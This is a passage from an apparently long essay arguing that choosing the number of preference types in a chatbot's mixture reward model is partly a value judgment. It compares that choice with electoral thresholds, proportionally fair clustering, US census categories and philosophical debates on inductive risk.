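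In February 2024, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected as inadmissible several challenges to Germany's approval of a European act that introduces a 2% threshold. Later that year it ruled on the Bundestag's 5% threshold. According to its press release, *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), the court found that the aim was legitimate and 5% was a suitable level, but the rule excluded more parties than it needed to.

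Germany's 2023 reform removed an exception that gave a party below 5% of the national vote its share of seats if it won at least three constituencies. Without that exception, the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria, could have fallen below 5% and lost all its seats. Excluding it would not have prevented fragmentation, because its members would have joined the parliamentary group of its larger sister party, the CDU, with which it has shared a group since 1949. The exception applies again until the legislature passes a new rule.

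In the federal election of February 2025, parties that won no seats received about 14% of the vote. One of them, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, had 4.98%.

### Applying the courts' tests to K

Both courts accepted that some groups may go unrepresented so that a parliament can do its work, but they disagreed about whether a group's small size is itself a reason to leave it unrepresented. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that thresholds may encourage currents of thought that are "sufficiently representative". The German judges rejected the argument that only parties able to pass a threshold are representative enough, and noted that small parties can contribute much to political debate.

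A developer could give either kind of reason for merging the 80 people with another group. The first is that a separate reward function for them would be too inaccurate to serve them, which is a claim about how the system works that other people can check. The second is that 8% of the population is too few to bother with. The second reason would fail under the German standard, but a developer could easily hide it behind a selection criterion, because a penalty for extra types looks the same whichever reason motivated it.

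The German requirement to review a threshold when conditions change also has a counterpart in reviewing K as the amount of data grows. In the earlier example, having ten times as many annotators lowered the size floor from 5.7% to about 1%. A group of 3% might reasonably share a type in the first version of a system, when there is too little data to model it separately. That reason no longer justifies keeping the same K once the developer has collected ten times as much data.

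The CSU ruling suggests also testing whether a less exclusive design would achieve the same goal. A small type that shares features with larger types adds little to a model's complexity, just as a small party that sits with a larger one adds little to a parliament's fragmentation. Before excluding a group because a fully separate reward function would need too much data, a developer should therefore consider a partly shared one.

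These tests do not produce a value for K. Voters have a legal right to equal votes, which is why the German judges demanded such strong reasons, but nobody has a right to a preference type. Even though voters have that right, the Strasbourg court gave states wide discretion and tolerated a threshold twice as high as most of Europe's. A developer would have to choose between the two standards of proof, and the right choice probably depends on the stakes. Merging people who disagree about the length of an answer into one type needs less justification than merging people who disagree about medical advice.

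### Proportionally fair clustering

The quota also has a precise counterpart in clustering theory. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, consider n people and k cluster centres, and assume that each person wants a centre as close as possible. Any n/k people are entitled to their own centre if there is one they would all prefer. The number n/k is the Hare quota, with people in place of votes and centres in place of seats.

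In a reward model, a centre would be a reward function. A person's distance from it could be the share of a fixed list of comparisons on which the person's choice differs from the one the reward function favours. Write d(i, y) for the distance from person i to a possible centre y, and D with subscript i for the distance from that person to the nearest centre in the chosen set X. A set S of people is a blocking coalition against X if

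$$|S| \ge \left\lceil \frac{n}{k} \right\rceil \quad\text{and, for some centre } y, \quad d(i,y) < D_i(X) \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

where these brackets mean rounding up. A clustering is proportional if no blocking coalition exists. The idea comes from the core in economics, which is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by using only its own share of the resources.

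The next table shows how many centres each group in the population of 1,000 is entitled to if its members agree on where to put them.

| k | People needed per centre | A (700 people) | B (220 people) | C (80 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 334 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 77 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

With k=12 the quota is 84, so the 80 people first have a claim to their own centre at k=13. They may well get one at a smaller k. If everyone in group A has identical preferences, one centre satisfies all 700, so at k=3 the other two can go to B and C.

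But a proportional clustering can also force a small group to share a centre. Suppose k=3 and the A group consists of two camps of 350 people, with identical preferences within each camp. Both camps exceed the quota of 334, so each must get its own centre, which leaves one for B and C to share. Chen, Fain and colleagues give a more extreme example with six people and three centres. Two people are at one point, two are at another point nearby, and the other two are each very far from everyone else. The quota is two, so each pair gets a centre, and at least one of the isolated people ends up arbitrarily far from any centre. Standard methods that minimise total distance would instead give each isolated person a centre and make the two pairs share the third. Chen, Fain and colleagues list robustness to outliers as an advantage of their definition, but it is a disadvantage for a person with rare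 preferences.

Large groups can need the protection as well. In another of their examples, a planner has to place three parks. A third of the population lives in a spread-out suburb, and a third lives in each of two compact urban centres that are close together. Minimising total distance puts two parks in the suburb and makes the urban centres share one, although each is entitled to its own. A mixture reward model can treat a group in the same way, because training puts the types where they most improve the overall fit. People who agree closely can lose their type to a group of the same size whose members disagree more.

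#### How much a proportional clustering can guarantee

A proportional clustering does not always exist. The counterexample uses two groups of three people, very far apart, and three centres. One group therefore gets at most one centre. Its three members have a choice of three possible centres, x₁, x₂ and x₃, at these distances:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 | 1 |
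| Third person | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the group gets x₁, the first two people would both halve their distance by moving to x₃, and two people are enough for a quota. If it gets x₃, the first and third people would prefer x₂, and if it gets x₂, the second and third would prefer x₁. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another by a majority.

Chen, Fain and colleagues therefore relax the definition. A clustering is ρ-proportional if no coalition of quota size could reduce every member's distance by more than a factor of ρ by moving to a new centre. Because of the cycle, no ρ below 2 can be guaranteed. They also prove that a clustering with ρ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, always exists, and their Greedy Capture algorithm finds one.

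Greedy Capture draws a circle around every possible centre and expands all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people who do not yet have a centre, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns those people to it. The circles around open centres keep expanding, and the algorithm assigns any unassigned person they reach to that centre. Each opening assigns at least n/k people who had no centre, so the algorithm never opens more than k centres.

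The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose a coalition of quota size would prefer an unopened centre y, and let r be the distance from y to the coalition's farthest member. By the time the circles had radius r, some member i must have joined another centre x within distance r, because otherwise y would have opened. Let s be the distance from i to y. Moving to y divides i's distance by at most r/s. The farthest member can reach x through y and i, a distance of at most 2r + s, so moving to y divides that member's distance by at most 2 + s/r. Both limits equal 1 + √2 when r/s is 1 + √2, and one of them is lower for any other value. Moving to y therefore divides at least one member's distance by no more than 1 + √2.

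A factor of 2.41 is quite a loose guarantee for reward models. In the earlier example where the groups disagree on one comparison in seven, a separate reward function for the 80 people would mispredict 10% of their choices, and the majority's would mispredict about 21%. That is 2.1 times the error rate, so the guarantee would allow the 80 to share the majority's reward function even at k=13. The guarantee is much stronger when people's choices are very consistent, because a group whose members all sit exactly at one possible centre must get that centre.

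Protection also ends abruptly just below the quota. Even an exactly proportional clustering can leave up to 76 of the 80 worse off than they would be with some other centre, as long as the remaining four would not gain from that centre.

#### No list of groups, but still a k

The definition applies to every set of people large enough to meet the quota, so nobody has to list the groups that deserve protection. This is very useful for preference data, where the relevant groups may not match any demographic category and a developer may not know they exist. The guarantee Revel and colleagues proposed for choosing comments doesn't require such a list either.

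The developer still has to choose k, which determines how large a group must be to have a claim. Raising k from 12 to 13 lowers the quota from 84 people to 77, which gives a group of 80 a claim it did not have before. Nothing in the definition favours either value of k. The budget may settle how many public parks to build, but an extra reward function costs far less than a park, so a developer can't rely on a limited budget to the same degree when choosing k.

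Once someone has chosen k, the theory gives a way to state the consequences. A developer who sets k=5 can say that any 20% of the annotators who agree closely enough have a claim to a reward function, and that smaller groups do not. Other people can then check whether the system meets that claim. Chen, Fain and colleagues show that a random sample of people is enough for an approximate check. The required sample size grows roughly with the cube of k and hardly at all with the population.

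### Where the comparison fails

Parties have names, members and programmes before an election, so DEHAP's voters knew which party the threshold had kept out, and two of its candidates could bring a case. A preference type, by contrast, exists only once an algorithm has inferred it, and the 80 people with preference C may not know that 79 others agree with them. If the algorithm merges them into another type, they may notice that the chatbot's answers don't suit them, but they can't see that a different K would have helped. Usually only the developer can look for such groups.

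Voters and parties can also react to a threshold. Turkey's threshold was 10% in both 2002 and 2007, but the unrepresented share of the vote fell from 45.3% to 13.1%, partly because small parties ran independents or joined larger parties' lists. Annotators cannot react in these ways because they do not know the size floor and nobody organises them to stay above it.

This makes a high floor harder to defend by the reasoning in the Turkish case, which relied heavily on the ways round the threshold. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is letting users write instructions about the kind of answers they want. Like standing as an independent, this can work well for people who know about it, but it puts the burden on those whose preferences the system has already failed to represent. It also does little for people whose preferences are hard to put into words.

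The argument from stability is harder to apply to reward models. A parliament with too many parties may be unable to form a government, which would harm every citizen, including supporters of the small parties. A system that uses a population average or routing has no similar risk of deadlock, because neither method requires negotiation. Computing an average is as easy with 13 reward functions as with three.

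Some other combining rules create a similar problem. According to the Turkish judgment, coalitions in the 1970s were fragile because small parties had disproportionate influence over policy. The worst-off rule can likewise let one small type, even an invented one, determine everyone's answers, and a larger K makes this more likely. This is a good argument against combining a large K with the worst-off rule, but a weak one against a large K under other rules. A developer who wants to recognise small groups could therefore change the combining rule instead of merging those groups.

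The cost of testing might justify a limit on the number of types, much as stability is used to justify an electoral threshold. If each type has its own model, the company has to test every model before release, because an untested one could harm the people it serves. If the company can test only five models properly, releasing 13 would make the system less safe. This argument resembles the German aim of keeping an institution able to function, and it would have to meet the same standard of evidence. The company would need to show what testing costs now and reconsider the limit when testing becomes cheaper.

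Even then, the cost limits the number of models that a company releases, which can be smaller than the number of types it learns. A company that trains a single chatbot on 13 reward functions still has only one chatbot to test. It could also learn 13 types, release five models, and use the 13 reward functions to measure how badly each group fares with its assigned model. The 80 people would still have to share a model, but the company would know that they existed and how much worse off sharing had left them.

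## Group categories in surveys and censuses as a comparison

For a developer, choosing K, the number of preference types, is more like deciding which groups will appear in census tables than like setting an electoral threshold, because a threshold applies to parties that already exist.

### How a group gets into the tables

A group can disappear from census results at several points. It may have no box on the form. If people write its name in, staff may code their answers into a larger group. Even a group with its own code may be too small for the census office to publish its numbers.

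A census can move people between groups just by changing how it codes their answers. The Census Bureau's *What You Should Know About the Upcoming Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics* (2023) lists many such changes in the 2020 US census. The bureau gave "Okinawan" a code but counted Okinawans as Japanese. It had counted Sikhs as Asian Indians in 2010, but made them a separate group after extensive discussions with the Sikh community. It also moved Afghans, Kazakhs and four other Central Asian groups from the White category to the Asian one, so somebody who wrote "Afghan" in both censuses was counted as White in 2010 and Asian in 2020.

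There are two technical reasons to merge small groups: estimates based on few people are imprecise, and a table about few people may reveal who they are. Collecting more data improves precision but doesn't protect privacy. A census that reaches everyone has no sampling error, but people in its smallest groups are still the easiest to identify. Neither reason helps decide whether Sikhs differ from other Indian Americans in a way the country ought to record. That is a question of recognition, which someone would have to answer even with perfect data.

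### The Middle Eastern or North African category

American federal agencies take their racial and ethnic categories from Statistical Policy Directive 15. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 1977, largely because agencies had new civil rights laws to enforce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the first version had four races and classified Hispanic origin separately. In 1997 OMB split Pacific Islanders from Asians, after criticism that the categories did not reflect the country's growing diversity. In its latest revision, OMB (2024) calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not intended to have a biological or genetic basis.

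Under the 1997 rules from the U.S. Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies counted people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin as White. MENA groups had long asked for their own category. OMB did not add one in 1997 because the public disagreed about how to define it, for example by language or by geography, and OMB called for more research.

Much of the evidence came from the 2015 National Content Test, in which the Census Bureau tested different questions on 1.2 million homes. It then did about 75,000 follow-up interviews to learn how people understood the questions and preferred to identify. Federal research found that MENA respondents understood the new category and chose it when it was available. A public consultation in 2023 drew more than 20,000 comments, and nearly all of those about the MENA category supported it. A few commenters objected, some because they knew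 of people from the region who consider themselves White. In March 2024, OMB made MENA one of seven minimum categories and merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin.

The test results also helped settle who belonged in the category. Many commenters wanted the category to explicitly include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. But most people who identified with those groups had not chosen MENA when it was an option in the test, so OMB left those groups out of the examples and asked for further research.

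OMB rejected requests for several other categories. Most comments about descendants of people enslaved in the United States favoured counting them separately, but supporters disagreed about the name, and some civil rights groups feared that the change would make the Black population harder to count. Other people asked for an Italian or Mediterranean category, or for separate South Asian and Southeast Asian categories. OMB added only MENA, which had been through years of testing and consultation. To be added, a group therefore needed organised support and research, and both are hard to get for a group that nobody has counted.

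The group's small size was not the obstacle that it would be in a reward model. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) estimates the group at 3.1 to 5.2 million people in 2024, or roughly 0.9% to 1.5% of the population, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. In the earlier example with 1,000 annotators making 40 comparisons each, choosing the number of types by AIC or BIC would not give a group that small its own type.

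Size did affect which groups got boxes within each category. In the first draft, the six MENA boxes were meant to cover the region's variety, with the two largest Arab nationalities from the Middle East (Lebanese and Syrian), the two largest from North Africa (Egyptian and Moroccan) and the two largest non-Arab nationalities (Iranian and Israeli). The final version has the six largest groups in the 2020 census, so Iraqi replaced Moroccan and Egypt became the only North African country with a box. OMB's reasons were precision and privacy, since larger groups give larger samples. Both lists have six boxes, so fixing the number of groups did not determine which ones were chosen, and the same is true of fixing K.

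### The standard in 2026

The 2024 standard is still in force, but the Census Bureau's largest survey, the American Community Survey, does not use it. OMB (2025) confirmed that the standard remained in effect but gave agencies more time to adopt it. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that the Trump administration might not use the new categories. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their adoption plans. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the final compliance deadline is now September 2029. In May 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey.

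In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census, starting in 2030. Race has appeared in every census since 1790. The bureau argued that the count should be "colorblind" and that questions about personal characteristics such as race could distort it (Census Bureau, 2026).

Contreras (2026) explains in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the bureau could still collect such data through other surveys and government records. Civil rights advocates object that this would give officials more power to determine people's race and ethnicity. The bureau has not said whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, a person's race in the census would be much like a preference type, because somebody else would infer it and the person might never learn the result.

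### Minimum counts in the 2020 census

In its 2010 tables on detailed groups, the Census Bureau published a group's population for an area only if the group had at least 100 people there. In 2020 it dropped the minimum for national and state totals and lowered it to 22 for counties, towns and census tracts. For broader regional groups, such as Caribbean or Polynesian, the local minimum was 94. A county with 80 Fijians would have had a published figure for them in 2020 but not in 2010.

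Larger groups get more detail, as the next table shows.

| What the bureau publishes about a detailed group | People needed, nation or state | People needed, county, town or tract |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | No minimum | 22 |
| Sex and 4 age bands | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sex and 9 age bands | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sex and 23 age bands | 7,000 | 20,000 |

Because these numbers are public, the groups they affect can respond to them. Advancing Justice – AAJC (2024), an Asian American civil rights organisation, called the new minimums an improvement on those of 2010.

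A reward model could usefully apply a sliding scale, in which a small group that shares features with larger ones starts with a few parameters of its own and gains more as its data grow.

The bureau protected people's privacy in these tables by adding small random errors, or noise. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that in internal tests, the bureau found it could re-identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking their records to commercial data. For local figures, the published total is usually within 11 people of the actual count, so a group of 22 might appear as anything from 11 to 33. Noise of that size hardly matters for a group of 20,000.

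In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to the data over concerns that it made statistics less accurate and trustworthy. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that staff must now make the data coarser, for example by grouping ages into ranges, or withhold them as a last resort. The bureau acknowledges that this can reduce the detail about small groups. The policy could therefore raise the minimum size a group needs to appear in the tables.

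Even the privacy reason for a minimum depends on a judgment about how much risk to accept. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that speakers at a panel with the bureau's acting director said the acceptable level of risk "is and always has been a policy decision". A statistician can estimate the chance that someone will identify a person in a table, but choosing between a 1% and a 0.1% chance means weighing that person's privacy against the value of the table. The same is true of a small preference type that could reveal who its members are.

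### Opinion groups found by clustering

Opinion researchers sometimes sort people by their answers instead of asking which group they belong to. The Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology divides Americans into nine groups. *Hidden Tribes*, published by More in Common in 2018, divides them into seven. The projects asked different questions, and both sets of groups may be useful, but neither seven nor nine is simply the number of political types in the United States. Pew's researchers compare several groupings by how well they fit the data, whether the groups are large enough to analyse, and whether they make sense politically.

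Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, show how such choices affect a small group. They used eight questions from a 2016 survey of more than 4,000 Americans, on subjects such as abortion, guns and welfare, and kept the 3,081 people who had answered all eight. They built a network by linking people with very similar answers, and lowered the required similarity until at least 80% of the people were in one connected network. The final network contained 2,714 people.

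The other 367 people were left out before the search for groups began because their combinations of opinions were too unusual to connect them to the rest at that level of similarity. A developer who removes annotators with odd answers as a quality check could exclude a minority in the same way.

Dinkelberg and colleagues next used an algorithm that repeatedly removes the links that bridge parts of the network, until the network splits in two. The first split produced groups of 2,673 and 41. Because they had decided to split the larger group again whenever the smaller one was less than 5% of its size, they split the 2,673 into groups of 1,818 and 855. The larger was mostly Democrats and the smaller mostly Republicans.

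The 5% rule suited a study of polarisation between two large camps. It would be harder to justify in a chatbot, because the 41 people would still be users. The algorithm had already found them, and the researchers needed the 5% rule to get the two groups they were looking for.

Dinkelberg and colleagues recommend an elbow plot as a general way to choose the number of groups. The analyst plots people's squared distances from the centre of their group against the number of groups. The distance falls with each extra group, and the analyst looks for a bend after which it falls much more slowly. If there is no clear bend, the choice depends on what the groups are for. Dinkelberg and colleagues also considered using the number of political parties, but noted that a party can contain distinct groups.

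### Whether hidden types can change people

In *Making Up People* (1986) and later work, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people can change them. People who learn that experts see them as a certain kind of person may think and behave differently. The experts' description then no longer fits, and the experts have to revise it. Hacking called this a looping effect. It does not occur with quarks, whose behavior does not depend on what physicists call them.

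People who are told they belong to a named opinion group may start to identify with it. Pew and More in Common have both published quizzes that assign people to such groups. Dinkelberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which clusters of opinions became markers of group identity.

A preference type can affect people who have never heard of it, even though they cannot identify with it. Hacking did not think that looping required everyone to know their classification. A young child who does not understand a diagnosis can still grow up differently because parents and teachers respond to it. Similarly, a chatbot that routes users by type treats them differently because of their classification, and their later feedback reflects that treatment.

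Suppose a developer sets K=2, so that the 80 people in the C group share a type with the B group, and then collects new comparisons from users as they chat. Most of the answers those 80 people see will suit the B group's tastes, so their comparisons will reveal less about how the C group differs. If each comparison reveals half as much, Δ in the size-floor formula falls from 0.25 to 0.125. With 1,000 annotators making 40 comparisons each, the floor under BIC then rises from 5.7% to 16%. The 80 people would have qualified for their own type before the developer merged the groups but no longer do, so the new data would seem to support the original choice of K=2.

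This loop can occur even if nobody's preferences change. People might also come to prefer the answers they are used to, but showing that would require evidence from users over time. The data problem is easier to prevent, because a developer can show some users answers written for other types and learn from those comparisons. Under a population average, everyone gets answers from the same chatbot, so neither loop depends on a person's type, although the answers still affect what people can compare.

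### Contesting a category

A census form at least lets people notice that they do not fit its categories. In 2020, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either reported no race or were counted only in the residual category "Some Other Race". OMB treated this trend as one of the main signs that its categories no longer matched how people saw themselves.

A mixture reward model has no residual category, because each person's probabilities over the K types must sum to one. Suppose two types are equally common, and a person's choices have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a hundred million under the second. The algorithm assigns them a 99% probability of belonging to the first type, although neither type describes them well. A developer who wants something like the census's residual category can look for people whose choices are very improbable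 under every type, given how many choices they made.

People can also argue about census categories before anyone uses them, because the categories have names and the government publishes their definitions. Supporters of the MENA category could point to a specific rule that counted Middle Eastern and North African people as White and propose a replacement. When the Census Bureau proposed dropping the race question, Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign site, counted 149,928 public comments by the November deadline. Contreras cites an analysis of about 52,000 of the earlier comments, in which 86% opposed the proposal. People with strong feelings are the most likely to comment, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show that people knew about the proposal and could oppose it. A company could cut the types in its reward model from 13 to three in a routine update, and nobody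 outside the company would know.

The right to choose one's own category is fairly recent. The 1977 version of the directive called for placing people of mixed origin in the category that reflected how their community saw them. OMB made self-identification the preferred method only in 1997. Agencies may still use records or an observer's judgment when people can't answer for themselves.

Being able to contest a category does not guarantee a good or quick result. The MENA category took 27 years to go from a research topic to a federal standard, and two years later the Census Bureau decided not to use it in its largest survey. Public categories are also easy for opponents to target. Michigan Public reports that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 agenda called for a review of the new race questions because they might favour progressive political aims. A developer could reasonably worry that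 publishing its preference types would invite similar fights, but if it hid them, someone inside the company would still choose them and the people affected would be unable to contest the choice.

### What demographic labels miss

Census categories would be a poor replacement for preference types because people in the same demographic group often want different things from a chatbot, although average ratings can also differ between groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

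Agreement within the groups was still low. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups they compared. Each person rated only five responses, so some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or wavering, but these groups clearly did not share one view of what is toxic.

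A real difference between demographic groups can still be a poor predictor of individual preferences. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women and two preference types of equal size. In the first type, 90% prefer response s to response t, and in the second, 20% do. Four-sevenths of the men and three-sevenths of the women belong to the first type. As a result, 60% of men and 50% of women prefer s, a gap that a large survey would easily detect. But a developer who knows only people's gender can do no better than guess s for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. Knowing people's types raises that to 85%.

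Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found a similar advantage in real ratings. Sorensen's method uses a person's judgments to infer a short written description of the values that could have led to them. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in those judgments. Sorensen then used them to sort raters into a fixed number of clusters, which were far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size. The 70% figure applies only to the individual descriptions, but the comparison with demographics is good evidence for inferring types from behaviour. It also fits with the sexism-annotation study by Mohammadi and colleagues, whose English clusters had no significant association with any demographic trait they tested.

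Sorensen still had to set the number of clusters, so better predictions do not remove the need to choose K. Demographic data also remain useful, because discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race and sex, and a developer who never records these traits cannot check whether a model works worse for a protected group. It makes sense to learn the types from people's choices and then use demographic categories to test the result.

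A developer who uses only such a test can miss a large gap between preference types. In the example with two types, a chatbot that always gave s would suit 60% of men and 50% of women, a gender gap of ten percentage points. The gap between the two types would be 70 points.

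## The argument that choosing K is partly a value judgment

The case for calling the choice of K partly a value judgment has four premises:

1. Data and a selection criterion often leave several values of K defensible.
2. Those values treat identifiable people differently.
3. Choosing among them requires weighing the harm of wrongly merging a group against the harm of wrongly splitting one.
4. That weighing is a value judgment.

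Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on the system. Premise 1 holds for the Spanish sexism annotators, where K=2 had the better silhouette score but the researchers had good reasons to use K=3. It fails when people fall into two large groups that disagree about nearly everything, because only K=2 is defensible. Premise 2 holds for the 80 people with preference C, since a developer can compare the fitted models and list who shares a reward function at K=2 and at K=3. It fails if the chatbot would give everyone the same answers at either K.

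Choosing K is only partly a value judgment because evidence rules out many options, such as K=5 for the Spanish annotators or K=1 for two opposed camps. Choosing among the remaining options requires a value judgment. Value judgments also have some influence on which options remain, because someone has to decide how badly a model must fit before ruling it out.

### Weighing two kinds of error

Premises 3 and 4 draw on an old debate in the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Most people would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.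 Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run this risk throughout their work, not only when they announce a conclusion. The main example is research on whether dioxins, a class of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter standard of statistical significance means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, and missed dangers harm public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

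Even classifying the evidence took judgment. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. In the last evaluation, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Douglas argues that someone classifying a borderline slide, knowing how regulators will use the result, should consider which error would be worse.

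A developer choosing K makes a similar tradeoff between inventing a type, which is like a false alarm, and merging a distinct group into another, which is like a missed danger. A larger penalty for extra types leads to fewer invented types but more merged groups. Collecting more comparisons from each person reduces both errors.

Suppose q is the probability that a group's preferences really differ from everyone else's. Let M be the harm of merging the group if they do, and S the harm of splitting it off if they don't. Splitting then has the lower expected harm if

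$$qM > (1-q)S, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{S}{S+M}$$

Suppose q is 30%. If the chatbot gives medical advice, a developer might judge merging four times as harmful as splitting. The threshold is then 20%, so the group gets its own type. If the disagreement is only about the length of answers, the developer might judge splitting twice as harmful as merging, because every extra type leaves less data for the others. The threshold is then 67%, so the group shares a type even though the evidence is the same.

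M and S also fall on different people. Merging harms the members of the group, while splitting can harm people in other types, who lose the benefit of the group's data. Preference data can help estimate the size of each loss, but they cannot determine how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Counting every wrong prediction equally is a reasonable policy, but it is also an ethical position on how much errors about each person matter.

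Some philosophers reject this use of inductive risk. One critic, Brian MacGillivray, defends value-free risk assessment. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) grants that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintains that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The formula above is an example, since it gives a threshold only after someone has supplied M and S.

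### Choosing a model for a purpose

Rudner's argument concerns hypotheses, which are true or false. "These 80 people prefer response t to response s" is such a hypothesis, but "this population has three types" often isn't. *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2022) therefore distinguishes inductive risk, the risk of endorsing a false factual claim, from representational risk, the risk of representing something in a way that is inadequate for one's own or somebody else's purposes.

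One of their examples is a clinical trial that compares a new drug with a placebo. The result may be true but of little use to doctors, who want to know whether the new drug is better than the one they already prescribe. The choice of comparison determined what the trial could show, and it would be wrong to call a bad choice "false".

Sometimes a model needs a false number to work well. A climate model that leaves out the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation may compensate by using altered values for gravity between the equator and the poles. Other numbers have no true value to match. For example, ice crystals in clouds fall at many speeds, but a model may need a single speed for all of them.

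The choice of K usually fits this description better than Rudner's. In the population of 1,000, a model with K=2 correctly represents 700 people as sharing one preference and the other 300 as differing from them. That may be enough for a company to decide whether to offer a second style of answer. But it is inadequate for finding out whether the chatbot serves small groups badly, because it doesn't represent how the 80 differ from the 220. Whether K=2 is a good choice therefore depends on the model's purpose, even when the population is the same.

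Judging whether a model is adequate therefore requires deciding whose purposes count. Harvard and Winsberg point out that drug companies, regulators and patients can want different comparisons from the same trial. Similarly, a company may want only a few types because they are cheaper to test, while the 80 people want answers that suit them. This supports premise 4 even without uncertainty, because a developer who knew all 1,000 people's preferences perfectly would still have to decide which differences to represent.

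People can also keep using a representation after its original purpose has passed. Harvard and Winsberg cite an interview with a health economist who had made up a model's assumptions with a colleague in a week to meet a deadline. Other people were still using those assumptions in a distant country. A developer could easily copy K=2 from an experiment that used it only because the researchers had simulated two groups.

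### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet inoculating a monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch cannot serve both, so the scientist should instead report the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

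For K, this means an analyst should report how well each value fits, which people would share a reward function, and how accurately each model predicts each person's choices, rather than just announce that there are three types. This is good advice because it keeps the analyst from hiding a preference for large groups in a penalty term and gives other people something to disagree with.

But reporting every K only passes the decision to someone else, because the company still has to release a system. In Jeffrey's own account of choice, a person who bets on whether lake ice will hold can adjust the stake to suit the odds, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Releasing a chatbot that routes people among three models is more like skating, because a member of the C group either has a suitable model to use or doesn't.

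A developer who avoids choosing K by averaging the predictions of models with different K, weighting each by its probability, still relies on earlier choices that affect those probabilities. In the size-floor example with 40 comparisons per person, treating BIC as an approximate probability gives odds of about a million to one against a separate type for the 80 if the sample size is the number of comparisons, but overwhelmingly in favour if it is the number of annotators. The average would therefore be almost the same as one model or the other, depending on which count is used. Changing M and S would hardly matter unless one harm were about a million times the other.

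Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest against this view of science. Harvard and Winsberg add that Jeffrey never claimed to have shown that science could be free of values. They argue that even reporting a probability usually involves representational choices, such as which of several permissible methods to use to calculate it. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate their results, advisers cannot avoid value judgments.

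Jeffrey also mentioned the alternative of making a separate decision for each use, which suits K well. For example, a company could learn more types for testing than it uses in its products. Each K then needs to be adequate only for its own purpose, although somebody still has to choose both numbers.

### Leaving values to the combining rule

Another objection is that developers should learn people's preferences as accurately as possible and make all the ethical choices in the combining rule. If the 80 deserve more influence, the developer can give their type more weight. This would have the advantage of keeping the value judgment in one visible place.

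But a combining rule can use only the information in the model. At K=2 in the example with responses s and t, the merged type's approval rates are 57.7% for s and 62.7% for t. These rates would be the same if all 300 of its members were lukewarm about both responses, but in fact only 10% of the C group approve of s. Any rule that uses only the types' shares and approval rates must choose the same response in both cases, so no such rule can protect the C group specifically.

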